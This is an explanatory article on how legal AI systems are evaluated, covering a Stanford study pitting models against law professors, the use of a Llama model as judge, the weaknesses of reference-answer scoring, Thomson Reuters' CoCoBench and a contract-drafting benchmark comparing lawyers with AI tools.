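| Length | 0.634 | 65% |
| Ease of reading | −0.262 | 43% |
| Teaching devices, such as questions to the student | −0.371 | 41% |

The other four features, including confident tone and structure, had no clear relationship with winning. Length, or something correlated with it, did matter. But the judges did not reward easy-to-read prose, which weakens the idea that the models won on fluency alone. The judges may have liked dense prose because it sounded more professional.

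The models also won more often than these features predicted. The gap was especially wide where the wording most favored the professor, and Salinas and colleagues conclude that the content of the answers explains at least part of the models' lead. Some of the unexplained advantage could still come from style, because seven measures of wording can miss signs that an answer was typed in a hurry. The analysis may also attribute to length some of the advantage that came from content.

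In Stanford Law School's interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, Julian Nyarko, who led the study, said he thought the models' answers were often more complete and included unusual cases and "exceptions of exceptions", while the professors' answers went straight to the point. Repeating some of the comparisons with the professor's answer as the longer one would test the effect of length more directly, as the follow-up to JudgmentBench did with its weaker answers.

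### More models, judged by a model

Asking the professors to judge every new model would have taken too much of their time, so the researchers used Meta's Llama-4 Maverick as a judge. They validated it on 754 pairs of answers. For each professor, they took the majority vote of the other professors, then checked how often the professor and Llama each matched it. Llama matched the majority as often as the most typical professor did and more often than most of the others.

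He and colleagues recommend a similar comparison, but this one was easy in one respect. A program that always preferred a model's answer to a professor's would have agreed with the judges in about 75 percent of the comparisons between the two. Llama could have done well partly through the same preference, so the overall result doesn't show how well it can rank two strong models.

Llama then judged 42,652 comparisons among 11 AI systems and the professors. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, followed by ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the systems ranked above the average professor. Nyarko says in the interview that the gap between people and AI grows as models improve, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Salinas and colleagues are more confident in the general pattern than in the order of systems with similar scores. The professors' answers were still the ones they had written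 in three minutes.

The professors preferred plain Gemini to NotebookLM, which had access to the casebook, in about 60 percent of direct comparisons, and in 58 percent when the casebook contained the answer. Llama also ranked Gemini alone well above a commercial tutor that runs on Gemini and uses the casebook. Salinas and colleagues suggest that the model could already answer questions on first-year contract law without the casebook, and that the long text interfered with its answers.

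A model can't have already seen a client's unpublished contract, so this result is no reason to withhold the contract from it. The result does show that experts can prefer an answer that is harder to trace to its source. The professors did not have to trace each statement to a page of the casebook, so they had little reason to favor a traceable answer.

### When the reference answer is the weaker one

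If experts prefer a model's answer to the reference answer, scoring by similarity to the reference penalizes the model for giving a better answer. Suppose an expert's reference answer for the services contract with the short liability cap makes three points: clause 9.2 caps the supplier's liability, the cap is three months' fees, and the playbook requires at least twelve. A model makes the same points and adds that clause 9.3 refers to insurance instead of confidentiality, and that "fees" may not have its defined meaning.

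If the scorer counts only points that match the reference, the model's recall is 3/3, its precision is 3/5 and its F1 is 0.75. A model that copied the expert would score 1.00. If one of the expert's points were wrong and the model corrected it, only two of the model's five points would match, and its F1 would fall to 0.50.

Experts' mistakes in an answer key also limit how high a model can score. An incomplete reference answer can lower the score of a better answer even when everything in the reference is true. This is rarely a problem for a narrow checkpoint such as "payment falls due within 45 days", since there is little to add to a correct verdict.

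How much a reference distorts the scores depends on who wrote it. In the Stanford study, judges preferred the models' answers to the weakest professor's 97 percent of the time, but to the best professor's only about half the time. Someone who hired one of the 16 professors to write reference answers would not have known in advance how good those answers would be. Judges also flagged an average of about one in eight of the professors' answers as harmful, so some of the references would have been poor examples to follow.

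Benchmark builders could have experts choose blind between the reference answer and the model's answer, but this requires new expert judgments for every model. They could also treat the reference as a minimum, requiring its important points and checking anything extra against the contract. This requires a grader who can recognize a sound point that the reference lacks, which is harder than matching text.

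### Reference answers for six-hour tasks

Most benchmark builders give their experts more than three minutes, and carefully written reference answers should be harder to beat. Thomson Reuters, which sells the legal assistant CoCounsel, has such answers in its own benchmark, CoCoBench. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes hundreds of tasks, each with a "gold-standard response" that attorneys drafted and reviewed. Tyler Alexander, who is responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, calls the method "ideal-response evaluation" because the response defines what correct and complete work looks like.

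In August, Alexander (2026) reported in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 of the tasks. The company estimated that these would take a lawyer an average of six hours each. In one task, a client facing an antitrust lawsuit needs a memo on the claims and its possible defenses. The attorneys considered correctness, completeness, readability and overall fitness for use, and judged CoCounsel's answer stronger than the reference on nearly 40 percent of the tasks.

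That is just under 20 tasks. If the figure is sound, the "ideal" response was not ideal on any of them, and scoring CoCounsel by similarity to it would have understated CoCounsel's quality. Thomson Reuters (2024) published a small example of this. The question was whether a customer could assign a contract in a merger without the provider's consent. The attorneys' short answer was "Yes, with 30 days' prior written notice", and the model's was "Yes, with notice". The model included the 30 days elsewhere in its answer. The model judge still marked the short answer incorrect because it differed from the reference, although it accepted the answer as a whole.

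The 40 percent figure is not directly comparable with Stanford's 75 percent because the tasks were longer, the references took more work, and Alexander doesn't explain how the attorneys treated ties. On the remaining 60 percent or so, the reference may have been better or just as good.

Alexander also doesn't say how many attorneys there were, whether they worked for Thomson Reuters, how the company chose the 50 tasks, or whether it hid which answer was CoCounsel's. The company wrote the tasks and references, runs the benchmark and sells the product, so it had much more to gain from a good result than the Stanford professors did. He writes that realistic testing changes the leaderboard, but he reports no other system's score. He also doesn't report how many of CoCounsel's 50 answers were fit for use, which would matter more to a buyer.

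### Contract drafts against a pass mark

*Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting* (LegalBenchmarks.ai, 2025) gave 30 drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience, as LawNext reported in September 2025. The tasks ranged from standard clauses to terms for unusual deals. The study did not depend on a preference between two answers.

A draft counted as reliable if it followed the instructions, got the facts right and used the correct legal principles. According to HumanSignal's *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark*, two model judges assessed each draft. Legal experts decided the cases where the judges disagreed and spot-checked others, much as Harvey's researchers do for its answer key.

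| | Reliable drafts | Usefulness, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, average | 56.7% | 7.53 |
| General AI tools, average | 58.3% | 7.24 |
| Legal AI tools, average | 57.6% | 7.27 |
| Best lawyer | 70.0% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most reliable tool | 73.3% | |

The average lawyer scored 56.7 percent for reliability, while Gemini, the best of 13 tools, scored 73.3 percent. On average, the lawyers and the tools were almost equally reliable, and Gemini beat the best lawyer by only 3.3 points, or one task in 30. With 30 tasks, the margin of error on Gemini's score is about 16 points either way. The lawyers' drafts were slightly more useful on average than those of either group of tools, although one legal tool, August, scored 8.13 for usefulness.

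The lawyers and the AI tools made different kinds of mistakes. One lawyer wrote a penalty of 9 percent instead of 10, an error no AI tool made. In a task that combined a template, a term sheet and emails, only the human lawyer copied all the company details correctly from a screenshot. When a draft carried a high legal risk, legal AI tools added an explicit warning 83 percent of the time and general AI tools 55 percent, while the lawyers never did. This difference may partly reflect how the lawyers interpreted the task, since a lawyer who read it as a request for a clause might have noticed the risk and still left out a warning.

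Anna Guo, a practicing lawyer, started LegalBenchmarks.ai as a community project. The results gave the makers of legal tools little to advertise, since their products were no more reliable than general ones. HumanSignal had a clearer interest in presenting the mix of model judges and experts as a success, whichever tool won. The evaluation ran on its software, and its account of the study ends by inviting readers to contact its sales team.

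Whether a draft passes can also depend on which expert reviews it. In his interview, Nyarko describes asking Claude Opus to draft a company charter for a venture-capital deal from a short list of terms. Nyarko, who teaches contract law, thought the charter looked fine, but a colleague who specializes in venture financing dismissed it as trash. After about a week of work on the instructions, and with the industry's model documents to follow, Claude produced agreements that specialists considered very good. Nyarko makes clear that this was an informal trial, but a panel of contracts professors like him might have passed the first charter.
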